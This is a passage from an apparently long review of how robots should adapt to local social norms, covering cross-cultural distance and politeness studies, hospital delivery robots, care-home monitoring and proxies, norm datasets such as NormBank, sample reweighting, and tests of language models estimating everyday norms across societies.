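In the first experiment, the robots stood still and silent. In a second, with mostly the same people, the robots walked up to the participant and stopped at about 65 cm in one trial and 85 cm in the other. Arabs and Germans each split evenly over which distance they preferred. If people wanted a robot to keep the distance they had chosen for themselves, Arabs should have preferred 65 cm and Germans 85 cm.

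Half of the participants noticed no difference in distance. Others were too unsettled to care about it, because the robots spoke gibberish apart from "hello", and two Germans thought the robots were planning an attack. Among those who did notice, five of six Arabs preferred the closer robots, and four of seven Germans preferred the more distant ones (one had no preference). The researchers see a tendency in the expected direction, but too few people chose between the two options to establish one.

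Anxiety about robots predicted participants' preferred distance better than culture did. Before the experiment, participants completed a questionnaire on negative attitudes toward robots, and the two cultural groups scored about the same. Regardless of culture, those who later preferred the closer robots had an average score of 2.75, compared with 3.68 for those who preferred the more distant ones. Eresha and colleagues ran this analysis after their main prediction had failed, so the result needs replication. Still, it suggests that a robot could predict a person's preferred distance better from visible nervousness than from birthplace.

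Designers also cannot copy distances from human conversation. Eresha and colleagues cite estimates of about 51 cm between European Americans and 23 to 25 cm between Arabs, but their own participants stood much further than that from the robots. The robots were knee-high and on the floor, so people may have stepped back to see them. In *Making Appearances*, Joosse, Lohse and colleagues likewise expect that the norms for approaching people will not transfer one to one to robots, because robots have different features.

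Politeness seems to help in a wider range of circumstances. The eight studies in *Politeness in Human–Robot Interaction* used a robotic arm and a mobile robot, neither humanlike, in a table-setting task. They included older and younger adults and showed the robots both on video and live. People viewed the interaction more favourably when the robot was polite. Politeness is therefore a reasonable default, but these studies don't establish what counts as polite in a given community.

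Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Salem, Ziadee and Sakr (2014) as evidence that people from different cultures perceive politeness in robots differently. Kumar, Halloun and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the influence of culture and gender on older adults' perception*, compared cultures within one country by having older Jewish and Arab Israelis interact with polite and impolite robots, some of which made mistakes. The polite robots followed three rules from the linguist Robin Lakoff: don't impose, give options and be friendly.

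These rules can conflict, and communities may resolve the conflict differently, though it is hard to imagine a community that would reject the rules themselves. A robot that asks an elderly man which of four cups he would like is giving him options, but he may feel that it is imposing on him and that a considerate helper would have brought the usual one.

### Passing someone in a corridor

Which side to walk on is easier to state than most of the norms in this section. Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *ACME* that people in the United States, Spain and Germany prefer the right side of a walkway, and people in Singapore, Japan and India the left. ACME is a collection of recordings for training robots to move among pedestrians. Eight teams in five countries gathered 29.35 hours of data from robots and 43.5 hours of pedestrian movements filmed from above.

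Recordings have an advantage over ratings because nobody has to interpret a scale. But they show what people do, which is not always what they demand of one another. People also drove or guided the robots, so a system that learns from the robot data will pick up the local operators' habits. Seven of the eight sites were university campuses and the other was a science museum, so the collection probably varies much more in geography than in the kinds of people it includes.

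The type of robot also varied with the country. Pedestrians met a four-legged robot in Singapore, a suitcase on wheels in Japan and a mobile service robot in Spain. If people in Singapore kept further away than people in Spain, the reason might be wariness of four-legged robots rather than culture. But the teams also used four-legged robots in Germany, and suitcases and a service robot in the United States, so each type appeared in two countries. Comparing two countries that used the same type of robot would be a much better test of culture than comparing all five at once.

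*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) bears on how much it matters whether a robot that knows the local side for passing uses it. In the experiment, 45 people at an American university walked back and forth along a two-metre-wide laboratory corridor while a robot came the other way. Each person met five versions of the robot. One moved early and visibly towards a side that the researchers had picked at random. Two others also signalled a side, but adapted to where the person seemed to be going. The fourth made its destination obvious by heading straight for the end of the corridor, and the fifth only avoided collisions.

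Participants had a convention, since 69% of all encounters ended with the person and robot passing on one particular side. The robot that signalled a randomly chosen side broke this convention 51% of the time, but people still coordinated with it better than with either of the two robots that gave no signal. They reached a safe passing course 1.22 seconds before the closest point, compared with 0.28 seconds for the collision-avoiding robot and 0.08 for the one heading straight for the end. They also changed speed less abruptly. The two robots without a signal usually passed on the conventional side (76% and 81% of the time) because the person had to choose the side, and did so only at the last moment.

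This did not make people like the random robot more. On a nine-point scale, they rated its competence at 5.05, the same as the robot that only avoided collisions, and rated the two adaptive robots at 5.75 and 5.66. Another 45 people walked the corridor while listening to a recording and answering questions about it. The adaptive robots still helped them settle on a side earlier, but this group's ratings did not differ between the robots.

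The study shows that a robot can break a walking convention and still be easier to pass than one that follows it by accident. However, the participants were mostly young adults meeting one slow robot in a quiet corridor. In a crowded station in Singapore, a robot that signalled clearly and then took the wrong side might block a whole stream of people, so the study does not show that walking conventions are unimportant.

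The adaptive robots also come close to what Americans and Chinese wanted in the hallway scenario. Both groups wanted the robot to give way to a person on the wrong side, which it can do only if it follows the convention by default and can depart from it.

### What to change from country to country

Language and walking side are the clearest candidates to set locally. People nearby notice a mistake in either immediately, and the robot can correct it as soon as someone replies in another language or steps to the other side. Averaging makes no sense for walking side, because the average of left and right is the middle of the corridor. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, the robot that went straight down the middle received the lowest competence rating.

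Using an average distance in both places would probably do little harm. The midpoint between the Arab and German results is about 76 cm, only 10 cm from each, and half of the participants did not notice a difference of 20 cm. A robot could start at that distance and back away from anyone who seemed uneasy. The result from the first experiment did not hold up when the robots moved, which weakens the case for separate national distances.

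Of the household differences, tact has the strongest case for being an adjustable setting. Averaging the two countries' ratings gives 5.05 for honesty and 4.54 for tact, so a robot that followed the average would be blunt everywhere, even with Chinese owners, who clearly preferred tact. But the evidence is a single online survey with poorly matched samples. A robot in a Chinese home might reasonably start out being tactful about its owner's clothes, but it should let her ask for honesty instead.

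Labels that cover a whole region are riskier still. *Understanding Cultural Preferences for Social Robots* (2021) surveyed 794 people in Germany, Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia about the roles, appearance and abilities they wanted in a robot. Preferences differed between cultures, but also within countries of similar cultural background. In *Social robots on a global stage*, Lim, Rooksby and Cross reviewed two decades of experiments and also describe the links between culture and responses to robots as complex. An "Arab" distance setting for a robot in Amman would be based on data from 12 people, and when robots actually approached people, half of the Arab participants preferred the German setting.

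## Patients, families and staff in hospitals and care homes

A nurse handling an emergency and a patient waiting for a blanket in the same hospital may judge a robot's knock on the door very differently. Some patients and residents are too ill or confused to report their norms, so relatives or staff answer for them.

### One delivery robot on two kinds of ward

Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in organizations*, carried out an ethnographic study of staff at work in a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot. Staff in the medical units resisted the robot, while those in the post-partum units, which look after mothers who have just given birth, made it part of their routine and social life. According to the review *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care*, the study used grounded theory, building its categories from the material collected instead of testing a hypothesis.

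A press account reposted as *How do people react to a robot colleague?* identifies the robot as TUG, a box-like machine that finds its own way through corridors and lifts and announces its deliveries aloud. It behaved the same way everywhere, but staff reacted differently. One worker on the post-natal ward called it "my buddy". On the oncology ward, a member of the nursing staff who was on the phone when it spoke threatened to kick it in the camera, and some staff did kick it.

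Mutlu and Forlizzi trace the contrast to how patients' needs shaped the work. Boinot (2010), in *A robot as a co-worker?*, explains that oncology staff constantly handled urgent cases and often had to drop a task to take a patient to the operating room. The robot ran on a fixed schedule and needed someone to load its linen, so the job didn't get done if everyone was busy. The post-natal unit had fewer emergencies, and a maintenance worker who didn't have to move patients was always there to load the robot. In the medical units, heavy traffic and clutter also stopped the robot, and staff thought it created more work than it saved.

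Some of this is inconvenience, and a broken lift would have annoyed the oncology staff too. But staff also said they felt "disrespected", and one complained of having to stand aside for patients while the robot "just barrels right on". These are complaints about norms in Malle and colleagues' sense, because staff were demanding from the robot the same conduct they demanded of each other.

The two wards may not have had different norms. Staff on both would probably agree that nobody should interrupt a nurse during an emergency, but emergencies were much more common on the oncology ward. A robot that could recognise when someone was busy might therefore not need separate norms for each ward. A robot without that ability could at least stay quiet on the oncology ward and chat on the post-natal ward. Averaging ratings across the hospital would hide the difference between the wards.

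### People who gain nothing from the robot

In a Danish hospital, the conflict was between two groups of staff who used the same basement corridors. The hospital had installed robots in 2016 to spare its kitchen staff from hauling heavy carts of cutlery. For *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals*, Tornbjerg and Kanstrup (2021) interviewed 26 employees, including 16 kitchen staff, and watched two of the robots at work.

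The corridors had one lane for pedestrians and cyclists and another for the porters' trucks, but the hospital had not formally assigned the robots to either. They often drove slowly down the middle and stopped whenever a person or object came close. This infuriated staff, who did not realise that the robots stopped to avoid hurting anyone. The porters had little room to get past and gained nothing from the robots. Frustrated workers switched the robots off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them. The kitchen staff could not tell whether a late robot had broken down or a colleague had stopped it, and eight of the 16 did some of the robots' work themselves.

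The kitchen staff used the robots, while the porters were bystanders who wanted a clear corridor. Adapting the robots more closely to their users would not have helped the porters. A vote among the people interviewed would also have gone to the kitchen staff, although the researchers found interviewees through personal referrals, so that majority is weak evidence of what the whole workforce wanted. Either policy would have failed in practice because a few angry porters were enough to stop the deliveries, so even a designer who cared only about the kitchen staff would have had good reason to consult the porters first.

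Hospitals can easily ask the wrong people whether a robot's behaviour is acceptable. For *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024), physicians at Sant'Andrea Hospital watched ten videos of an assistive robot and rated its behaviour from 1 (absolutely unacceptable) to 5 (perfect). Average acceptability was about 82%, and no lower in crowded scenes than in quiet ones. Yet crowding was one of the main sources of trouble in the medical units Mutlu and Forlizzi studied. A physician watching a video does not have to get a trolley past the robot, so these ratings are weak evidence about what nurses and porters will accept.

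Staff often like hospital robots. *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?*, a review of 40 studies, found 14 that described benefits for employees. But staff don't always like the robots their employers buy. MultiCare, an American healthcare system, introduced Moxi delivery robots in 2023, invested in 14 of them, and had suspended the programme by 2025. According to *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*, nurses said the robots were annoying and got in the way, and administrators said they made no financial sense.

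### Monitoring and visits by robot

A care home robot that can detect a resident's fall can also see her undress. Staff and relatives interviewed for *Implementing monitoring technologies in care homes for people with dementia* mostly justified monitoring by safety, and considered its effects on privacy and freedom of movement slight by comparison. Staff at one home, Conifer Gardens, had hoped that a location system would let residents move around more freely, but found it more useful for preventing fights between residents.

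Cameras were more controversial. None of the homes in *Moving beyond 'safety' versus 'autonomy'* used video, but a resident's daughter thought it would "keep everyone on their toes", and a care worker said that staff with good practice had nothing to hide. The managers at Conifer Gardens objected, mainly because of residents' privacy. A designer who recorded only whether each person approved of cameras would think they disagreed about the same thing, when the daughter was thinking about watching the staff and the managers about watching the residents.

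Several studies suggest that concern for safety and concern for privacy do not divide neatly between relatives and older people. In *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots*, researchers gave older adults and professional caregivers the same questionnaire after they had interacted with a robot. The older adults were more favourable to the robot watching an older person for falls or signs of illness (p = .03). They also gave higher ratings to three of the other 12 functions, and caregivers gave significantly higher ratings to none. The overall gap was small, with averages of 4.6 for older adults and 4.5 for caregivers.

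*Stakeholder Perspectives on In-home Passive Remote Monitoring to Support Aging in Place* found a similar pattern in New Brunswick, Canada. People with sensors in their homes had few concerns about their own privacy. Their relatives and friends worried about the residents' privacy but thought the added security was worth the intrusion. One client acknowledged that sensors might give her more privacy than having support workers come into her home.

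But these older people lived in the community, and someone in a care home may have less power to refuse. Residents in studies reviewed by *Values of Stakeholders Involved in Applying Surveillance Technology for People With Dementia* saw surveillance as something that came with living there and felt that it made them safer. They may have approved of it, or they may have been resigned to it because they depended on the home for everything. *Distant Presence* also cites an interview study in which people with dementia were seldom aware of the technology at all, so a lack of complaints from residents does not show that they agreed to it.

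People may also accept a sensor but object to who sees the data. Everyone consulted for *IoT/Sensor-Based Infrastructures Promoting a Sense of Home, Independent Living, Comfort and Wellness* welcomed sensors that monitored safety but agreed that nobody should share personal information without permission. They also worried that technology would reduce human contact.

Telepresence raises both concerns. A telepresence robot carries a screen and a camera, and a relative can steer it from another city. The daughter steering it is then the user, and her mother may be a bystander in her own bedroom. The daughter thinks she is visiting, but a care worker who is washing her mother sees a camera come through the door. (The New Brunswick clients anticipated something like this when they said that carers and visitors might find monitoring intrusive.)

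Following the daughter's wishes is risky because she has the strongest motive to look. *Perceptions of care home residents, families and staff about wearable devices* warns that relatives' need for reassurance may lead them to favour technology even when residents lose some privacy, autonomy or dignity, especially when relatives make decisions on a resident's behalf. If the robot knocked and waited for someone in the room to let it in, the daughter would be following the same norm as visitors who come in person. This would help less in deciding whether she may count the call as her weekly visit, because that depends on what she owes her mother.

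### Reminders, refusals and robot pets

Suppose a robot reminds Mr. Olsen to take a tablet and he refuses. It could drop the matter, ask again in ten minutes, tell the nurse or tell his son. The nurse is responsible for his medicines and wants to know. The son might prefer the robot to keep asking. Mr. Olsen may see a second reminder as nagging and a message to his son as a betrayal. Their views may also depend on the tablet, since few people would treat a missed vitamin and a missed heart drug the same way.

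Families and patients often disagree about whether to refuse life-sustaining treatment. *Depression of Family Caregivers Is Associated with Disagreements on Life-Sustaining Preferences* compared the wishes of people with dementia with those of their family caregivers. Patient and caregiver disagreed in 48.3% of pairs about tube feeding, 48.5% about resuscitation and 60.3% about mechanical ventilation. Where they disagreed, caregivers tended to want more treatment than the patient did. A robot that took its instructions from families might well persist for longer than patients wanted, though few people feel as strongly about taking a tablet as about being put on a ventilator.

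Families and staff can disagree about robots that look like pets. A son may find it demeaning to see his father stroking a mechanical cat, while care workers notice that the father is calmer with it on his lap. If the father believes the cat is alive, someone also has to decide whether to correct him. Staff who say nothing may feel that they are deceiving him, but a correction may upset him, and he may forget it and need another the next day.

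In two surveys about robot companions in general, the people most likely to introduce such a robot were less enthusiastic about it than those who might receive one. Most people in both *UNRAQ* groups gave positive answers about a robot's usefulness as a companion for an older person, but the share was lower among caregivers (62.2%) than among other respondents (70.7%). In the comparison of older adults with professional caregivers, the older adults rated the companion role higher (p = .009). Neither survey asked about robot animals, and people may judge a toy cat differently from a talking assistant.

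Most of the Arab family caregivers interviewed for *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* strongly objected to robots caring for older people and saw it as a violation of family values. Changing how a robot behaves would not make it acceptable to them, because their norm is about what children owe their parents. The older people themselves might disagree. For example, a father who hates having his son help him wash might prefer a robot, even if the son would be ashamed to provide one.

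### When someone else answers for the resident

Much of what researchers report about residents comes from other people. Of the 31 articles in the review of surveillance in nursing homes, 20 discussed residents' values, and 17 of those relied at least partly on proxies, people who answered on the residents' behalf. The proxies were nursing staff in 12 articles, informal caregivers in four, and developers of the surveillance technology in two.

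How closely a proxy's answer matches the resident's depends partly on whether the question asks for the proxy's own view ("What do you think is right for your mother?") or the resident's ("What would your mother say?"). *Self-reported quality of life in progressive cognitive decline* cites a meta-analysis of quality-of-life ratings in dementia in which proxies' own views differed from residents' answers by an average of 0.532 standard deviations. The difference was 0.250 when proxies tried to answer as the resident would. A robot's designers could therefore cut the average error by about half by asking proxies what the resident would say.

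A small average error can hide large mistakes about individuals. If one daughter wrongly thinks her mother minds being woken, and another wrongly thinks her mother doesn't, the errors cancel out in the average, but a robot relying on the daughters would get both mothers wrong. Measures of agreement within each pair avoid this problem. In the study of life-sustaining treatment, kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was about 0.3 for all three treatments. Caregivers who disagreed with the patient about resuscitation were more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who agreed (75% against 31.3%). Relatives may find everyday preferences easier to guess because they have seen many of them, such as how a mother likes her tea, but they may not know how she likes strangers to behave in her bedroom.

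Relatives usually belong to another generation as well. Among the 63 pairs in *Examining interrater agreement between self-report and proxy-report responses*, residents of Australian-style residential aged care averaged 87.6 years old and their proxies 66.5. Assumptions about older people and robots also differ by age. In *UNRAQ*, 56.8% of respondents aged 60 or over thought that older people want to learn more about robots so they can operate them, compared with 37.5% of younger respondents. A proxy who assumes that a resident couldn't operate a robot may not ask the resident about it.

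Staff have less family history to draw on, and some are reluctant to guess. Almost all the paid carers in *Exploring the views of being a proxy* had difficulty with the idea of answering for a client, because their training required them to involve the person as far as possible. All the unpaid carers were comfortable with it, but this does not show that they were more accurate. The proxies most willing to fill in a robot's questionnaire may just be more confident.

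Residents who cannot answer now may be able to later. *Transitions Between Self and Proxy Completion of Nursing Home Resident Care and Activity Preferences* (Block and Roberts, 2025) covers 357,321 American nursing-home residents whose preferences were recorded twice in 2019. The person answering changed for 40,799 of them, about 11%. In roughly a third of these changes, a resident took over from a relative or a member of staff. Dementia was nearly as common among residents who took over from their families (46.5%) as among those whose families took over from them (50.0%), so a dementia diagnosis is a poor reason to stop asking the resident.

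It is best to ask people about their wishes early if they will eventually lose the ability to answer. Articles reviewed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* recommend recording a person's values as well as specific preferences, and repeating the conversation as the illness progresses. One suggests repeating it every year or after any noticeable change. Knowing a person's values helps in deciding how a robot should treat them, because nobody can list every future situation. For example, if a woman says she hates being fussed over, her family learns something about how she might feel about a robot's reminders, even if she has never seen a robot.

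### What professional expertise covers

During an outbreak of stomach illness, most residents and relatives might approve of a robot carrying a favourite blanket from one bedroom to another. If an infection-control nurse objects, the robot should follow her advice even if she is outvoted fifty to one. The others wrongly believe the blanket is safe to move, and many would change their minds if she explained the risk. The infection could also spread to people who had no say in the decision. The case for following clinicians' advice is stronger in an emergency, because there is no time to consult anyone else and clinicians are responsible for the outcome.

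Riek and others at the University of California, San Diego, note that emergency department staff are interrupted as often as once every six minutes, which increases the risk of errors and harm to patients. If an emergency nurse says that a robot should not speak to her while she is preparing a drug, she is protecting her patient as well as herself, so her objection deserves more weight than a complaint that the robot's voice is irritating.

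The objection to giving clinicians extra weight is that they know what is likely to happen, but not how much it should matter to someone else. A nurse can tell a resident that walking to the garden alone makes a fall more likely, but not how much the walk is worth to him. Staff may also have to answer for it if he falls but not if he is bored, so they have a reason to be cautious that he does not share.

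Defenders can reply that professional training covers values as well as facts. The carers who hesitated to speak for their clients were defending residents' interests, and so were the managers who opposed a relative's suggestion of cameras. That is a good reason to listen to them, but other staff with the same training ranked privacy far below safety. People can be persuaded by a professional's argument for privacy without giving her rating extra weight.

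Residents should decide how they are addressed. A nurse has no special knowledge of whether Margaret Hughes should be called "Mrs. Hughes" or "Maggie", and if everyone on the ward says "Maggie", that may only reflect the staff's habits. But the nurse may have noticed that Mrs. Hughes now responds only to her maiden name. The robot should use that observation because it is evidence about Mrs. Hughes, and should give it the same weight if it comes from a cleaner.

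A care home could ask clinicians separately what would happen if the robot took a given action and how appropriate that action would be. Everyone else could see the clinicians' predictions before giving their own ratings, and each clinician's rating would count as one norm report among the rest. Where the predicted danger is serious, as with infection, the prediction could justify a fixed limit, which the robot must keep regardless of local norm reports. The home may also impose house rules on its own authority. But staff can describe almost any preference as a safety matter. "It will confuse the residents" might be a sound clinical warning about a robot cat, or it might mean that the speaker dislikes robot cats. A clinician who wants a fixed limit should therefore have to say what harm they expect and to whom.

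## Whose reports reach the robot: crowdworkers, students and language models

A care home can ask its own residents and staff what they expect of a robot, but designers usually collect reports about norms long before they know which building the robot will work in. They ask people who are easy to reach or, increasingly, a language model.

### People who are easy to recruit

Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra (2023), in *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?*, found that participants in human-robot interaction research, as in other research, came largely from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies.

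Much of the research in earlier sections fits the pattern, because it relied on Mechanical Turk workers, undergraduates or people on university campuses.

Recruiting outside the West solves only part of the problem. Li and colleagues' Chinese participants were still fairly young people recruited online. American crowdworkers live in the same country as the residents of an Ohio care home but belong to a younger generation. Online samples also leave out people who can't use the website, including some disabled people, and a robot may then serve them badly or even endanger them.

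### What the annotators of NormBank were asked

Designers can also take norms from an existing collection such as *NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), which contains 155,000. Each norm ties a behaviour to a setting and to particular circumstances. For example, a customer may drink coffee in a café, but a working barista may not.

The behaviours in NormBank came from a language model, GPT-3. The researchers prompted it for roles in each setting and for things people would or would never do there. It generated an average of 777 behaviours per setting, which filtering reduced to 113. Workers on Mechanical Turk then described the circumstances in which each behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. They could add circumstances but judged only the behaviours they were given, so NormBank probably has no norms for behaviours that GPT-3 didn't generate.

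The workers were experienced English speakers living in the United States in 2022. They had to pass a test and a trial round with personal feedback, and their median pay was $30 an hour. All this should have made them careful, but Ziems and colleagues acknowledge that the workers were not representative.

The list of possible circumstances included 195 countries, so Americans could be describing the norms of places they had never seen. One annotator marked honouring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians at Cambodian New Year, while another, who didn't know the custom, marked it as unexpected. The second answer could easily win a majority vote among American crowdworkers.

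When other people checked a sample of the annotations, they rated only 55% of the situations correct by majority vote. Some of the rest are presumably mistakes, while others reflect real differences between people, which Ziems and colleagues trace to age, profession and worldview. The 55% figure doesn't show how many are of each kind.

In NormBank, the word "expected" also covers both what duty requires and what people will very probably do. A robot that treated everything "expected" as an obligation would insist on things nobody cares about. Ziems and colleagues describe their entries as observations of social life and require users to agree not to take them as advice, which is a reason for caution about building them into a robot.

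### Norms written by the researchers

*NormAct*'s designers wrote one norm for each of eleven everyday tasks and produced 50 variants of each task by moving objects, people and the viewpoint. The paper doesn't describe a survey of any community.

Some of the norms, such as using the crosswalk, would find support almost anywhere. Others depend more on the household. In one task, the robot is thirsty at a friend's house and fails if it takes a drink instead of asking for one. Asking is reasonable on a first visit, but a host who has often said "help yourself" might find it too formal. In another task, the robot must come within 300 of the simulator's distance units before speaking to anyone. The Arab and German participants in Eresha and colleagues' experiment chose different distances for a conversation, so a single threshold may favour one group.

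GPT-4o-mini scored the tasks that depended on what the robot said, and a human annotator agreed with the automatic scoring in 238 of 240 cases. This shows that the software applied the rules as written, but not that any community holds them, and the paper warns that its norms are not culturally universal. *Where Norms and References Collide* offers a set of human-validated norms for tasks such as cleaning and tidying. Validation can catch a norm that makes no sense to anybody, but it is evidence only about the communities the validators come from.

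*NormAct* also tested whether NormBank helps a robot. The language model Gemini 3 Pro followed the relevant norm in 21.6% of scenarios with no guidance, and in 24.5% when given the five NormBank entries that a search tool ranked most relevant. A plain description of the important facts in the scene, with no norm attached, raised the figure to 67.1%.

The model had apparently already learned most of these norms but failed to identify when they applied. The researchers didn't check whether the retrieved entries were relevant, so a poor search may explain some of the result. More crowdsourced norms would do little for a robot that can't identify when the norms it already has apply. They might help more where the model has never learned the local norm, but none of the eleven tasks was designed to test that.

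### Reweighting a sample to match the site

If designers know how their sample differs from the people at the site, they can correct for it by poststratification. They divide the respondents into groups, take each group's mean rating, and weight it by the group's share at the site:

site mean = W₁m₁ + W₂m₂ + …

Here m is a group's mean rating and W is its share of the people at the site.

Suppose people under 60 rate a robot's use of first names at +1 and people over 60 rate it at −2, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. In a crowd sample that is 90% under 60, the mean is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, so the robot uses first names. At a site where 70% of people are over 60, the mean is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−2) = −1.1, so the robot should avoid them. The mean is negative at any site where more than a third of the people are over 60.

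If everyone agrees with their own age group, the local majority also reverses, but only once over-60s make up more than half of the local population. If the robot adapted to each user, the age mix would matter less over time, though the robot would still need a starting point for people it has never met.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. If the crowd sample had 100 people, the ten people over 60 would supply 70% of the weight, and each would count 21 times as much as a younger respondent. The weighted mean would be about as precise as a simple average of 20 people. With a standard deviation of 1.5 within each group, the margin of error would be about ±0.7. A mean of −1.1 would still be distinguishable from zero, but a mean within about 0.7 of zero would not.

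Reweighting assumes that the respondents in each group resemble the people they stand in for. If a crowd sample includes ten people over 60, they may be 64 and at ease with a computer, while many care-home residents are in their eighties. Giving those ten more weight raises the sample's weighted average age but doesn't add anyone who lives in a care home.

If nobody over 60 answered, m is unknown. Dropping the group and rescaling the other weights would give +1, which assumes that older people agree with younger ones. The designers know only that the missing mean lies between −2.5 and 2.5, so the site mean could be anything from −1.45 to 2.05. If everybody else gives a rating of +1, the designers can be sure that the site mean is positive only if the missing group makes up less than 29% of the site.

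Statisticians often use a regression model to estimate the views of groups with few or no respondents. The model might estimate the views of older Muslim women, for example, from those of older people, Muslims and women in general. This works when the effects of age, religion and gender simply add together, but not when the group has a norm of its own, as with the single-cell exceptions in the behaviour-by-situation grid.

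Designers also have to decide whether to weight each group by its share of the people at a site or by its share of the time spent there. A care home might have 40 residents, all over 60, and 30 staff and 60 regular visitors, all under 60. Residents are 31% of the people, which gives a mean rating of about +0.1 for first names. But they are there all day. If staff average five hours a day over the week and visitors 20 minutes, residents account for 85% of the time people spend in the building, and the mean becomes about −1.5. The same ratings therefore support opposite instructions, and collecting more ratings would not settle which to follow. Counting hours seems fairer for first names, because residents have to live with the result, but it would also give almost no weight to a visitor who comes once a week and finds the robot frightening.

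### Asking a language model about Americans

Surveying every site is expensive, but a language model can produce an estimate for any group in seconds. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, tested how accurate such estimates are for the United States. They used ratings from 555 Americans recruited through Prolific, another online platform, and balanced by gender, age, politics and education. The scenarios combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations, and each person rated 50 of the 555 combinations from 0 to 9.

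The researchers asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average American rating of each scenario, repeated the question five times and averaged the answers. Its estimates explained 89% of the variation in the average ratings. They missed the average by 0.68 points, less than any of the 555 participants did. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each came closer than at least 98% of participants. When the researchers rounded these models' estimates to whole numbers, as people's ratings had to be, each still came closer than at least 96%.

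However, the models predicted an average rating, while each person gave their own. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting what they think the shared norm is, not their private taste.

That is plausible where a norm is widely shared, but not where people disagree. If half of a community rated an act 0 and the other half rated it 9, the average would be 4.5, and every person would be 4.5 points away from it. A model that answered 4.5 would be closer to the average than everyone in the community, even though nobody gave a rating near 4.5.

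A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), removed this mismatch by having 320 people estimate American norms for the same 555 scenarios. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme answers even when asked for a population average. Averaging their estimates made them much more accurate, because different people made different mistakes. Averaging several models helped little, since they tended to make the same ones. Combining people and models gave the best estimates.

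Strimling and colleagues had already found that different models made similar errors, with pairwise correlations from 0.29 to 0.60. Their participants rated reading in church at 6.43, but GPT-4.5 rated it at 2.73, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated it too low. The researchers suspect that participants had hymns and scripture in mind, while the models' ratings reflected reading something like a novel. Mumbling may be the most polite way to talk at the cinema, but all four models underrated it.

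A designer who checks one model's answer against another's is therefore not getting a real second opinion.

### The same question about 90 societies

American norms may be the easiest for a model to estimate, since so much of its training text is American. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) repeated the exercise with the 90-society survey as the benchmark, asking four models to estimate each society's average rating for each of the 150 scenarios.

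| Model | Correlation across scenarios within a society | Correlation across societies for one scenario | Size of estimated differences between societies (survey = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

The models ranked the scenarios well within a society. They were much worse at ranking societies by how acceptable each finds a given behaviour, and they estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. This fits the American result, because norms depend mostly on the situation, so a model can score very well in any one country by correctly predicting the norms that nearly all countries share.

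Noise in the survey explains little of the weak correlation. Even with that noise, perfect estimates would have reached a correlation of about 0.90 across societies, and correcting for noise in both the survey and the models' answers raised the actual correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40. Within each society, the models also spread their ratings more widely than people did, so the weak correlation isn't just a result of models avoiding extreme numbers.

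GPT-5's accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. Its correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.12 for using a mobile phone and 0.07 for talking. The low figure for talking is a problem for robots, which will talk often. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, though they call this provisional because the survey covered only 15 behaviours.

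Students made up 70% of the average society's sample in the benchmark survey, so the models might have been describing the general public correctly while the survey described students. To test this, the researchers asked GPT-5 about university students specifically, but the correlation with students' ratings rose only from 0.28 to 0.30. They also found that students' averages had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the full sample, but this is less reassuring because most of the full sample were students.

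In a test of 16 societies and 30 scenarios, asking the models in the local language modestly raised the correlations across societies, by 0.04 to 0.12. It also made the estimated differences larger, though still smaller than the survey's. Larger differences were not always more accurate. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated differences rose from 41% to 82% of the measured size, but its correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the difference between them in either English or Arabic.

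When the researchers named no society, three of the models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. For Claude Opus 4.6, Australia came first and the United States second. But when the researchers compared these answers with the survey, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th out of 90 for closeness. A designer who forgets to name the country will therefore get the models' picture of America, which does not match real Americans' answers especially well.

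The models' errors were smaller in more developed societies, but most of that pattern disappeared once the researchers allowed for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied between scenarios. Evidence of a Western tilt also comes from a study of moral values, described by Dolan (2026) in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*, in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of others.

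Models released since these tests may do better. They include Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, which Eriksson and colleagues used in preparing the manuscript but did not evaluate. GPT-5.4 did no better than the older GPT-5, but it answered without the step-by-step reasoning that GPT-5 used. The two models that reasoned had the two highest correlations across societies, so the reasoning setting may matter as much as the release date, though four models are too few to tell.

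Even an accurate national average would not show disagreement within the country. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) report in *Whose Norms?* that people judging same-country contexts had relatively low agreement, and they attribute this to variation within cultures. The models in the 90-society test gave only one number per scenario, which is not enough to identify a local majority.

### A few local people

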